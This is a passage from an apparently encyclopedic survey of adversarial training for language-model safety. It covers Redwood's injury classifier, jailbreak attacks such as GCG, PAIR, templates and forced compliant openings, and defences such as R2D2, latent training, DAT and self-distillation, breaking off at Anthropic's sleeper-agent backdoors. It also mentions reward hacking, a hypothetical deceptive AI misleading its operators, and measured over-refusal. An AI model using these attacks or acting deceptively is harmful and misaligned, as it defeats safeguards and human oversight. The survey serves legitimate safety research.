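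To produce more of those examples with little extra work, the researchers paraphrased them using GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. They gave it a few sample rewrites that changed names and details but preserved any injury in the last sentence. For each manual example, they kept generating paraphrases until the classifier had accepted between five and ten. Labellers judged only about a fifth of the results injurious, so the rewriting often removed the injury.

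The third attack combined people with software. Contractors received an injurious snippet and had to edit it until the score dropped, while keeping the injury. The page helped them in two ways. When a contractor clicked on a word, a second language model proposed replacements that fitted the sentence, and the tool sorted them by how far each would lower the score. The page also highlighted the words most likely to matter. Each token's saliency was the magnitude of the gradient

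$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the classifier. A large value means that a small change to those numbers would change the score a lot. The gradient thus told contractors where to look, and the sorted list told them what to try.

In one worked example, the attack took 23 minutes. The original snippet, which described a search among dead bodies, scored 0.67. Substitutions suggested by the tool lowered the score to 0.066 but garbled the text. The attacker added a clause by hand, which raised the score to 0.11, and further suggestions reduced it to 0.0059. Another manual edit raised it to 0.072, and the final version scored 0.002. Much of the work was alternating between the tool's suggestions, which lowered the score but made the text less coherent, and manual edits to keep the injury intelligible.

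Redwood also tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker. No automatic judge existed for injuries, so the researchers trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for snippets on which the two disagreed. The disagreement was often a false alarm by one classifier rather than a miss by the other, and the attacker's snippets became repetitive. Ge and colleagues later used reward models as the automatic judge in MART.

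There is also a reason in principle to expect limited gains from automatic attackers here, which Redwood Research calls a "no free lunch" problem. If a program can pick out snippets on which the classifier is probably wrong, the developers could run it alongside the classifier in deployment and use its warnings to correct the mistakes. The program therefore adds no information about injuries that the defence could not have used already. It can still be worth having, because running several models at once is expensive and a single model can be trained on their combined outputs. People do add information that the defence could not have used, because they understand the stories better than a small classifier does but are too slow to run as part of it.

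### Results on ordinary stories

To compare the attacks fairly, the researchers trained four final classifiers on equal amounts of data. They trained the first only on ordinary snippets. For each of the others, they added adversarial snippets from one more attack and removed the same number of ordinary ones.

They tested all four on 100,033 new snippets drawn at random, of which people judged 2,447 (2.4%) injurious. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled disagreements.

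The share of injuries that a classifier misses is easy to count, but it isn't quite the number that matters. A user of the filtered system cares how often an accepted completion turns out to be injurious:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{P_{y\sim g}(y \text{ is injurious and accepted}\mid x)}{p_t(x)}\right]$$

The formula divides by $p_t(x)$ because the system keeps generating completions until the classifier accepts one. If the classifier accepts only one completion in ten for a violent prompt, that prompt will contribute few accepted snippets to a random test set, but in use the system will nearly always find an acceptable completion for it. The researchers therefore weighted each accepted snippet by $1/p_t(x)$, ten in this case, estimating $p_t(x)$ from 100 fresh completions of the same prompt. $F$ is the weighted share of accepted snippets that are injurious.

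| Training data | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate after filtering (95% interval) | Harmless snippets rejected | Readers' preference for the filtered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With manual examples | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 27.8% | 49.2% |
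| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Filtering reduced the share of injurious completions from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, a factor of roughly 800. The first row shows that the researchers achieved this whole reduction before any adversarial training. It came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold, which Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge may not be practical on other tasks. A general assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use, and it often couldn't try a different answer instead.

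The test detected no difference between the adversarially trained classifiers and the baseline on ordinary stories, but two or three misses per classifier are too few to support a firm conclusion. To distinguish a halving of the baseline's failure rate from chance, the researchers would have needed dozens of misses, and so about two million labelled snippets. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because a sample with so few misses may well have left out a rare prompt on which the classifier often fails. But the four classifiers also performed similarly at looser thresholds, where misses were more frequent, so a large undetected improvement is unlikely.

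The misses were mostly debatable and all came from four snippets. The researchers considered one snippet clearly injurious because it mentions a character who has died, and only the final classifier caught it. The other three merely hint at an injury.

The conference paper gives only the counts of misses, and the estimated failure rates come from an appendix to the longer preprint.

### Results under attack

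For the main test of robustness, contractors used the rewriting tool to attack the four classifiers for 14 days. Each contractor worked on a different classifier each day, without knowing which. The researchers measured robustness as the average working time per successful attack. An attack succeeded if the snippet scored below the strict threshold of about 0.002, rather than the 0.05 used during training, and other contractors confirmed that it described an injury.

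A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. These are the average times per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| All three attacks | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time an attacker needed with the tool. It increased the time needed without the tool by a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

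By the same figures, the tool sped up attacks by a factor of about 1.5 against the baseline classifier and 1.7 against the final one, which Redwood rounds to two. Its researchers had at first guessed, without measuring it carefully, that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. The first version of the paper, from May 2022, had no direct comparison, and they added one later. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without the tool.

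Two other findings suggest that the training helped. The time per attack rose with each successive classifier, including those that had not been trained on tool-assisted rewrites, so training on one kind of attack gave some protection against another. The final classifier also resisted most attacks that contractors had written against earlier classifiers, while attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of its remaining weaknesses therefore existed before retraining and were not introduced by it.

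The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier from 1 to 10 for how blatant the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The average was lower for the more heavily trained classifiers. In the worst example that fooled the baseline, a character has lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implies that somebody's father is dead. The evidence is thin, with one rater and forty snippets, and the result turned out to reflect the contractors more than the classifier.

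### The 40-minute failure and Redwood's retraction

A member of the Redwood team later used the rewriting tool to attack the final classifier. After around 40 minutes, he had produced a snippet that unambiguously described a character's sudden, gruesome death. The classifier's estimated probability of injury was 0.10%, well below the threshold. Ziegler and colleagues report that a researcher found a very similar example after about an hour.

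In several of the snippets that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, a gentle, romantic prompt leads into a few words of extreme violence, and the rest of the completion imitates an unrelated kind of writing, such as advertising copy. The blogger guesses that the classifier associated the beginning and end with other genres, and that the violence was too brief to outweigh them.

The attacker had written parts of these completions by hand, and the generator would hardly ever have produced them. Redwood deliberately allowed this because it wanted to rule out every feasible failure. It thought a deceptive AI system might behave quite differently in rare situations that nobody had foreseen. The snippet was therefore the kind of failure the project aimed to eliminate.

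In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged that the team had fallen well short of its target. Random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and blatant failures remained. Redwood also said that the announcement accompanying the paper in May had been too positive in tone, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much the team had accomplished. It added a notice to the original announcement.

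In the post, Redwood was equally careful not to conclude that adversarial training doesn't work, since poor choices in the training process could explain the weak results. It took the project as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness on a hard task easily "while making lots of mistakes".

### Why the classifier stayed breakable

Redwood Research calls its diagnosis informed speculation. Part of it concerns the examples the contractors wrote. They were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the completion injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely count, so they wrote hints and ambiguous remarks. In a typical example, a character casually implies that her companion slit someone's throat the day before. Labellers disagreed with each other on about 10% of the adversarial test examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. A miscommunication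 with a supplier made this worse, because labellers of the test data had no "unsure" option and marked many doubtful cases as injuries.

Training a classifier on borderline cases is unlikely to improve it much on blatant ones that look nothing like them. Redwood thought it should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injury that the classifier would still pass. This mistake also weakens the main result, because the 26 minutes measure how long it takes to find a weak failure, and nobody ran a comparable trial for serious ones.

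Redwood also retrained the classifier too rarely, updating it only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool. A contractor who found a trick that worked could therefore keep using it. If Redwood had collected many small batches and retrained after each, old tricks would have stopped working and contractors would have had to look for new ones. Wallace and colleagues had already seen this benefit of frequent retraining in 2021.

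### Recognising the attack

Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks. It may have become more likely to flag text with those signs without getting better at detecting injuries in other text.

Tool-assisted rewrites have a distinctive style, with strange word choices and rambling sentences. In the training data, about 62% of them were injurious, compared with 10% of ordinary snippets. A classifier could therefore reduce its errors by raising the score of anything written in that style, whatever happened in the story. With the threshold near 0.2%, even a small increase, from 0.1% to 0.3%, would turn an accepted snippet into a rejected one.

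A follow-up check is consistent with this explanation. Redwood ran the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites that it had not trained on, most of which were injurious, and more than 99% scored below 0.5, meaning more likely safe than not. So the classifier had not learned to recognise the injuries with any confidence, even though it rejected many of the same snippets at the strict threshold. Redwood attributed the poor fit to small models being unable to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that can't learn to recognise these injuries may still learn something easier.

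Classifiers that had seen only manual examples and paraphrases were already harder to break with the tool, even though they can't have learned its particular marks. This is some evidence that they learned more than the style of the attacks they were trained on. However, the same kind of contractor wrote or inspired every example, so all three attacks have features in common that the classifiers may have learned. A clearer test would compare how often the classifier rejects harmless text in the style of the attacks with how often it rejects ordinary harmless text.

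More rounds of training might have dealt with the problem. Once a classifier rejects everything that looks like an attack, only attacks that look like ordinary stories can get through, and training on those should teach it about injuries. This works only if the attacker is strong enough to keep producing such examples. Redwood expected the difficulty to persist up to transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change society fundamentally), because training on attacks that can't fool a model may teach it only to resist those attacks. Ge and colleagues later found a mild case of this with attacks built from odd strings of characters.

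### Failures of competence

The task was flawed as a rehearsal because a classifier must recognise every way a sentence can imply an injury to catch them all. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a character whose legs will be crushed unless she presses a button before time runs out. The completion says only that the timer ran out, and a small model may accept it because it fails to infer the injury.

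A misaligned AI system would fail for reasons other than lack of ability. The catastrophes that worry Redwood, such as a system hacking the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false information, take great skill, and a system could avoid them by doing nothing. In the fiction task, a model "trying its best" would still sometimes fail, and the obvious remedy, a bigger model, would teach researchers little about alignment.

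The team had anticipated this in its September 2021 post and proposed excusing the classifier when the generator did not understand the injury either. The researchers would test the generator's understanding by letting it continue the story and checking whether the character seemed hurt. They never settled how often the continuations had to show the character hurt, and the paper's measurements do not include this exception.

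Redwood Research later sketched a better version of the project. It would count only injuries that the completion describes vividly, and it would train the generator itself rather than a separate classifier. A very weak model would almost never fail, because it could write a vivid description of an injury only by accident. A model capable of writing such descriptions should also be able to learn to avoid them.

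### Criticism from outside

Soon after the first results appeared, a reader objected that the most important number had barely changed. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that an unaided person could no longer break the classifier. He argued that several successive doublings might eventually provide real safety, but that the first was probably the easiest. Redwood's researchers largely agreed, and replied that they had made more progress on attack than on defence and that larger models should learn more from each example.

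Another reader criticised the choice of task. False alarms do almost no harm in story-writing, so the researchers could use a strict threshold, but this made even the baseline classifier nearly perfect on ordinary text and left no room to measure an improvement. The reader argued that failures would be common enough to count on a task where false alarms also mattered. One of the researchers agreed that choosing such a task might have been wise, but pointed out that the classifiers had also performed alike at looser thresholds.

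The Astral Codex Ten blogger questioned whether the project's approach would carry over to a superintelligent system. Someone who tests a story-writing model gives it a situation and reads the result. Developers of a superintelligent system would need to put it in a situation and observe what it really did, and the blogger expected this to be much harder than the fiction task, even with a perfect classifier.

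### What Redwood planned next

Redwood still regarded adversarial training as one of the most promising approaches to high-stakes alignment. For its next experiments it chose simple tasks that a computer can check, such as Ziegler's example of judging whether a string of brackets is balanced, with every opening bracket properly closed. These tasks lacked the main attraction of the injury task, which was that only people could judge it. But a computer gives feedback much faster than human contractors, so the researchers could run many rounds of attack and retraining while still requiring the model to avoid failure on every possible input.

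The researchers hoped to learn which search methods find failures in language models, and whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones or training on the worst failures is necessary. They also wanted to know how often a model needs updating, and whether fewer, more varied batches of examples could replace constant retraining. Finally, they wanted to know whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

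## Training against attacks computed from the model's own internals (2024 to 2026)

Redwood's rewriting tool used the classifier's gradients to show contractors which words to change, but people still wrote the attacks. From 2024, several research groups, most of them at universities, automated the attack completely. Their attacker is an algorithm that uses the model's weights (its parameters) to calculate which change would do most to produce a harmful reply, and the model is trained to refuse despite that change. This is the min-max procedure from image recognition applied to chatbots. It differs from OpenAI's GPT-Red, where the attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Almost all of the work concerns jailbreaks of fairly small models with public weights.

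A language model first converts each token in a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that token. Its layers then transform the embeddings into further lists, called activations, which carry more abstract information about the text. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm with access to the model's weights can attack it by changing the tokens, the embeddings or the activations. A user can type only tokens, but changes to tokens take by far the most computation to find.

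### Attacking the words

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 kinds of attack on 33 models and proposed a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 generates attacks with an existing algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps replacing tokens in that string to make a particular compliant answer more likely. Gradients only narrow down the possible replacements, so GCG has to run the model on many candidates and keep the best. One attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor.

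At that speed, the researchers could not compute new attacks for every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each step they drew eight from the pool, improved them a little against the current model, and updated the model. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Let $x$ be an attacked prompt, $t$ the harmful answer that the attacker wants and $r$ a fixed refusal. The model gives these answers probabilities $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ and $f_\theta(r\mid x)$, and training minimises

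$$\underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}}\;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(r\mid x)}_{\text{toward the refusal}}\;+\;\underbrace{L_{\text{ordinary}}}_{\text{harmless conversations}}$$

Training Mistral 7B in this way for 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of the harmful tasks in the benchmark, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. R2D2 resisted every attack tested better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without attacks, but its advantage was smaller when the attack did not resemble GCG. One such attack is PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. R2D2 was less robust than the two Llama models on average across all attacks.

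R2D2 scored only slightly lower than a comparable Mistral model on a test of conversational ability (6.0 against 6.5), but the test missed a serious fault. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Polite phrasing also got it to answer dangerous requests. Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Redwood had suspected that its injury classifier relied on a similar shortcut. Many standard tests could not reveal the problem because they leave out chat formatting, and the model refused far more often when that formatting was present.

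### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues kept most of R2D2's objective and replaced its attacker. Their attacker leaves the tokens alone and adds a small list of numbers $\delta_i$ to the embedding $E(v_i)$ of each token $v_i$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \log f_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n\big)\quad\text{with } \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

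Here $\hat y$ is the harmful answer and $\epsilon$ limits the size of each change. In these experiments, the limit is between 5% and 10% of the length of a typical embedding. Embeddings can change gradually, as pixels can, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of testing thousands of candidates, and needs only ten small steps. The defender then learns to refuse despite the altered embeddings, and also trains on harmless conversations.

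The reduction in computation can be measured by counting forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients.

| | R2D2 | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per attack | 2,565 | 10 |
| Backward passes per attack | 5 | 10 |
| Time for one training step on Mistral 7B, one A100 | 1,568 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The researchers estimated that a whole training run needed 299 times less computation than R2D2. But they assumed that R2D2 took 2,000 training steps, while Mazeika and colleagues reported 500. If computation is proportional to the number of steps, the factor is closer to 75.

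The altered embeddings usually match no token in the model's vocabulary, so no user could carry out this attack. The method is useful only if the robustness carries over to attacks in text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using GCG, PAIR and one other text attack. All five became more robust on average, although PAIR still often worked on two of them. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 40% when the model was trained with R2D2. Repeating the training on one model without the attacks did not make it more robust, so the improvement came from the attacks. The tests used only 40 harmful requests. Larger values of $\epsilon$ made the models more robust but less useful, and eventually useless.

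A variant called CAPO doesn't use the harmless conversations. It trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer by a set margin relative to the original model's preference. This discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything. After this training, Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, resisted every attack in the main tests.

Researchers are still studying why training on internal changes that match no text should protect a model against text attacks, for instance in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). Theory also supports some carry-over between attacks of the same kind. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on adversarial strings of one length protects against quadratically longer ones,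 so doubling the training length would roughly quadruple the length the model can withstand.

### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training lets the attacker alter some of the model's internal computations within limits, almost exactly as Christiano had suggested. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied it to failures that developers have not foreseen. Someone searching through prompts may never guess what triggers such a failure, but the failure may depend on a pattern of activations that an algorithm can produce directly.

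Suppose that $f_\theta$ is the part of the model up to a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest. For inputs $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The attacker changes the activations in whatever direction most increases the loss, without aiming for a particular harmful output. These changes stand in for unknown inputs, and nobody expects a real attacker to edit activations. However, some of the changes produce internal states that no input could cause.

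One test used Redwood's injury data. Casper and colleagues trained a DeBERTa classifier, the kind Redwood had used, and tested it on attacks that Redwood's contractors had written. On a combined measure of ordinary and adversarial performance, changing the activations improved the classifier by only 1.1% more than changing the embeddings did. On images, its advantage over conventional adversarial training was 68%. Some versions of both methods also made a language model more susceptible to a trojan, a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted through its training data.

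Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used an attack designed to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. The attack altered activations at four layers spread through the model, but only at the positions of the prompt's tokens, and the model learned to refuse despite these changes. Training against an attack without a specific goal protected the model about as well against some jailbreaks and much less well against others.

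The researchers combined this with the embedding attack from Xhonneux and colleagues and compared the result with refusal training alone, which uses the same harmful requests without an attack. The figures are attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
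| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Reply forced to begin compliantly | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. In an experiment on Llama 2 7B, R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model as this method, but only about 36 times as many processor hours, probably because a computer can run many of R2D2's passes at once. The researchers attacked the Llama 3 model by hand and found that some jailbreaks still worked.

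### Ordinary rephrasings

By 2026, adversarially trained models could resist strings that an algorithm had optimised for hours, yet still comply when someone translated a request or put it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the requests used in training. Earlier methods look for the worst change to each request in a fixed set, which does little to protect against requests outside that set.

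In the notation of the paper, $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ is the worst loss the attacker can cause around a single example, and $q$ is the distribution of all prompts and responses in real language. The aim is to minimise

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

but in practice developers minimise an average over a small dataset. To get closer to $q$, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text and so can write a prompt to fit a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they gave it the start of a compliant answer and had it write 1,000 prompts that might have led there. They kept the 16 that worked best on the target model and then trained against embedding attacks on all 1,600 prompts. They call this distributional adversarial training, or DAT.

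They also proved that the risk measured on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the true risk. Here $M$ is an upper bound on $\ell_{\text{rob}}$, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how much the diffusion model's prompts differ on average from those in real language, measured by total variation (a distance between two distributions). Nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ is, so the theorem gives a reason to use good generators but doesn't guarantee that the measured risk is close to the true one.

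The researchers tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from another collection. The figures below are percentages for Llama 3 8B. Under "Any attack", a behaviour counts as broken if at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of safe prompts the model answered on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. MixAT, from 2025, combines attacks on tokens and embeddings.

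| Training method | GCG | PAIR | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding attacks | 4 | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Activation attacks | 9 | 15 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT reduced the success rate of any attack to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for embedding attacks alone. The DAT version answered 46.4% of the safe prompts, down from 74.8% for the original Qwen model.

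Most of DAT's advantage is against diffusion-generated prompts. Compared with training on embedding attacks alone, the Llama version did better against PAIR but worse against GCG, and the Qwen version did somewhat better against most of the other attacks. The diffusion prompts used for training and testing came from the same kind of generator, so the attack was not held out, although the test behaviours were new. The main comparison also omits the translated and past-tense requests that motivated the work. A controlled test gives better evidence for the explanation that coverage matters. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on those prompts without embedding attacks left the model vulnerable to other methods, and at least one attack succeeded on 88% of behaviours.

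The table also shows that the model trained on activation attacks answered fewer than half of the safe prompts in XSTest, while the original model answered two-thirds. This result is much less favourable to the method than the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues had measured. XSTest consists of questions that an over-cautious model is likely to misread, so it detects over-refusal that easier harmless requests can miss.

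### Recovering from an unsafe start

All these methods train the model toward a prescribed refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) argues that this mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so if an attack gets it to begin with "Sure", it is continuing from an opening that training on refusals never covered. Two models can have the same training loss even though one would always refuse after such an opening and the other would always comply.

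Their method trains a model on the replies it actually writes under attack:

1. The researchers attack the current model with several methods and keep the attacks that work.
2. One copy of the model, the student, receives an attacked request and writes a reply.
3. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the original request without the attack. It may also receive an instruction to refuse.
4. At every token of the student's reply, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the next token, and adjust the student to match the teacher.

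At step 4, the teacher continues the student's reply, including any compliant opening, but usually gives a high probability to words that lead back to a refusal. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over next tokens $v$ and $q$ the teacher's. Training reduces the divergence

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

A token, such as the next word of a dangerous answer, adds most to this sum when the student gives it a high probability and the teacher gives it a low one. This part of the training uses only replies that a judge model classifies as harmful. On ordinary requests, both copies receive the same prompt, and the same loss keeps the student close to its earlier behaviour.

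Let $R(w)$ be the probability that a reply beginning with the words $w$ ends in a refusal, and $K(w)$ the total divergence expected over the rest of the reply. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{student}}(w)-R_{\text{teacher}}(w)\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

If $K(w)$ is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The bound no longer restricts the difference once $K(w)$ reaches 2, and it does not help if the teacher itself fails to turn back. The training loss also only approximates $K(w)$.

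Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared their models with the published DAT models on 100 harmful behaviours. All figures are percentages.

| Model | At least one attack succeeded | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 44 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, self-distillation | 14 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT followed by self-distillation | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100 | 80.0 |
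| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, self-distillation | 8 | 44.0 |

The DAT models did worse here than in their developers' own tests, where the corresponding rates were 18% and 36%. This is mainly because PAIR succeeded on 35% of behaviours against the DAT version of Qwen, but on none in Hu and colleagues' tests. The same attack can evidently give very different results depending on how a group implements it and how long it runs. Self-distillation also had an advantage, because its training included every kind of attack used in the test, though on different behaviours. The results therefore give little indication of how it would do against an unfamiliar attack.

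In a further experiment, the researchers tested recovery directly by forcing Qwen's replies to begin with the opening tokens of a compliant answer. With eight tokens supplied, the DAT model no longer refused outright, but it seldom complied either, and mostly stopped or repeated itself. The self-distilled model still switched to refusing in a substantial share of cases, though less often as the forced opening grew longer.

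In 100,000 replies to harmful requests, the DAT version of Qwen gave the same reply 99.66% of the time, while the self-distilled version gave 99,981 different replies. DAT also made other wordings of a refusal less likely than they were in the original model. The DAT version seems to have learned to produce one sentence, which it could no longer use once an attacker forced a different opening.

Self-distillation did not solve over-refusal, and made it worse on Qwen. The original model refused 8% of harmless questions that use a word like "kill" in an innocent sense, while the self-distilled model refused 68%. When asked how to end a process in Python, the self-distilled model called the request inappropriate before explaining how. Its scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those would not have noticed the problem. The training on ordinary requests did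 prevent more severe over-refusal on Llama. After a single round without it, the model refused every safe prompt in XSTest, whereas with it the model answered 75.6% of them.

### Models that score text

Chatbot developers also depend on models that only give scores. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's replies during training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) extended adversarial training to all three. This work is easier with scoring models because a computer can recognise a failure. If someone alters an irrelevant passage and it then outranks a relevant one, the attack has succeeded, and nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

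The attacks included misspellings, word swaps guided by gradients, and unrelated sentences inserted into a text. For most of them, the researchers added a penalty whenever an altered text $\tilde d$ scored higher than the original $d$. With $s$ for the model's score and $w$ for the weight of the penalty, it has the form

$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\;s(\tilde d)-s(d)\big)^2$$

They also trained on changes to embeddings. Each method alone often failed to protect against the other attacks. Combining the methods made the models more robust, sometimes even protecting against an attack better than the method that specifically targeted it. The combination also made the models better at their ordinary tasks.

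Robust reward models matter because a chatbot in training may act like an attacker, learning to write replies that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Ge and colleagues had checked for it in MART. Tamber and colleagues report that chatbots trained with their hardened reward models did less reward hacking and were better aligned. They also found that a model can look more robust than it is if the search for attacks is too short.

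### Larger models and stronger attackers

Mazeika and colleagues studied six families of models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and found that robustness varied a great deal from one family to another but did not depend on size within a family. They concluded that training methods and data matter much more than size.

A success rate doesn't show how much computation an attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. It tests ordinary chat models and one with extra safety training, but none of the defences described above. The table gives results for Qwen2.5, with operations in trillions. The template attack inserts the request into one of several prewritten prompts that disguise it.

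| Model size | Operations, GCG | Operations, templates | Success within ten steps, GCG | Success within ten steps, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while that for templates rose less than threefold. Much of GCG's increase comes from model size rather than robustness, because GCG runs the target model many times at every step and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. GCG's success rate also fell from 99% to 73%, so the largest model was somewhat harder to break. An attacker would still choose the templates, which needed far less compute and nearly always worked.

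Safety training on one kind of attack can make another kind more effective. One version of Qwen3 4B was trained by reinforcement learning on hostile prompts in natural language. PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests to that version, down from 98% for the original, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. In Tulu 3, another model family, template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of assistant training and on 90% after the last. Later training with other aims can therefore make a model less robust.

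Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 scaling study by Howe and colleagues at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, as evidence that greater size alone does not consistently make models more robust. They also cite its finding that attacks improve substantially and predictably when the attacker has more computing power. This is a problem for adversarial training because developers fix the strength of the attacks when they train the model, and later attackers can use more computing power than the developers did.

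Attackers can also study a defence before they attack it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues designed attacks around how each of 12 published defences worked. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported that the defences almost never failed. The original tests had often used fixed sets of old attacks, or weak searches that took no account of the defence.

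Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that developers should try to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, since perfect robustness can't be achieved. Their figures probably overstate the effort an attack takes, because they allowed at most ten steps and did not adapt the attacks to each model's defences.

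## Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment and the limits of training on found failures

Meta, Redwood and the university groups all relied on an attacker that could produce the failure, or something close to it, during training. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and many colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested what happens when the attacker can't produce it. They built language models that misbehave only when a specific trigger appears in the prompt, then trained those models adversarially without using the trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on the attack prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

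### Building models with a hidden fault

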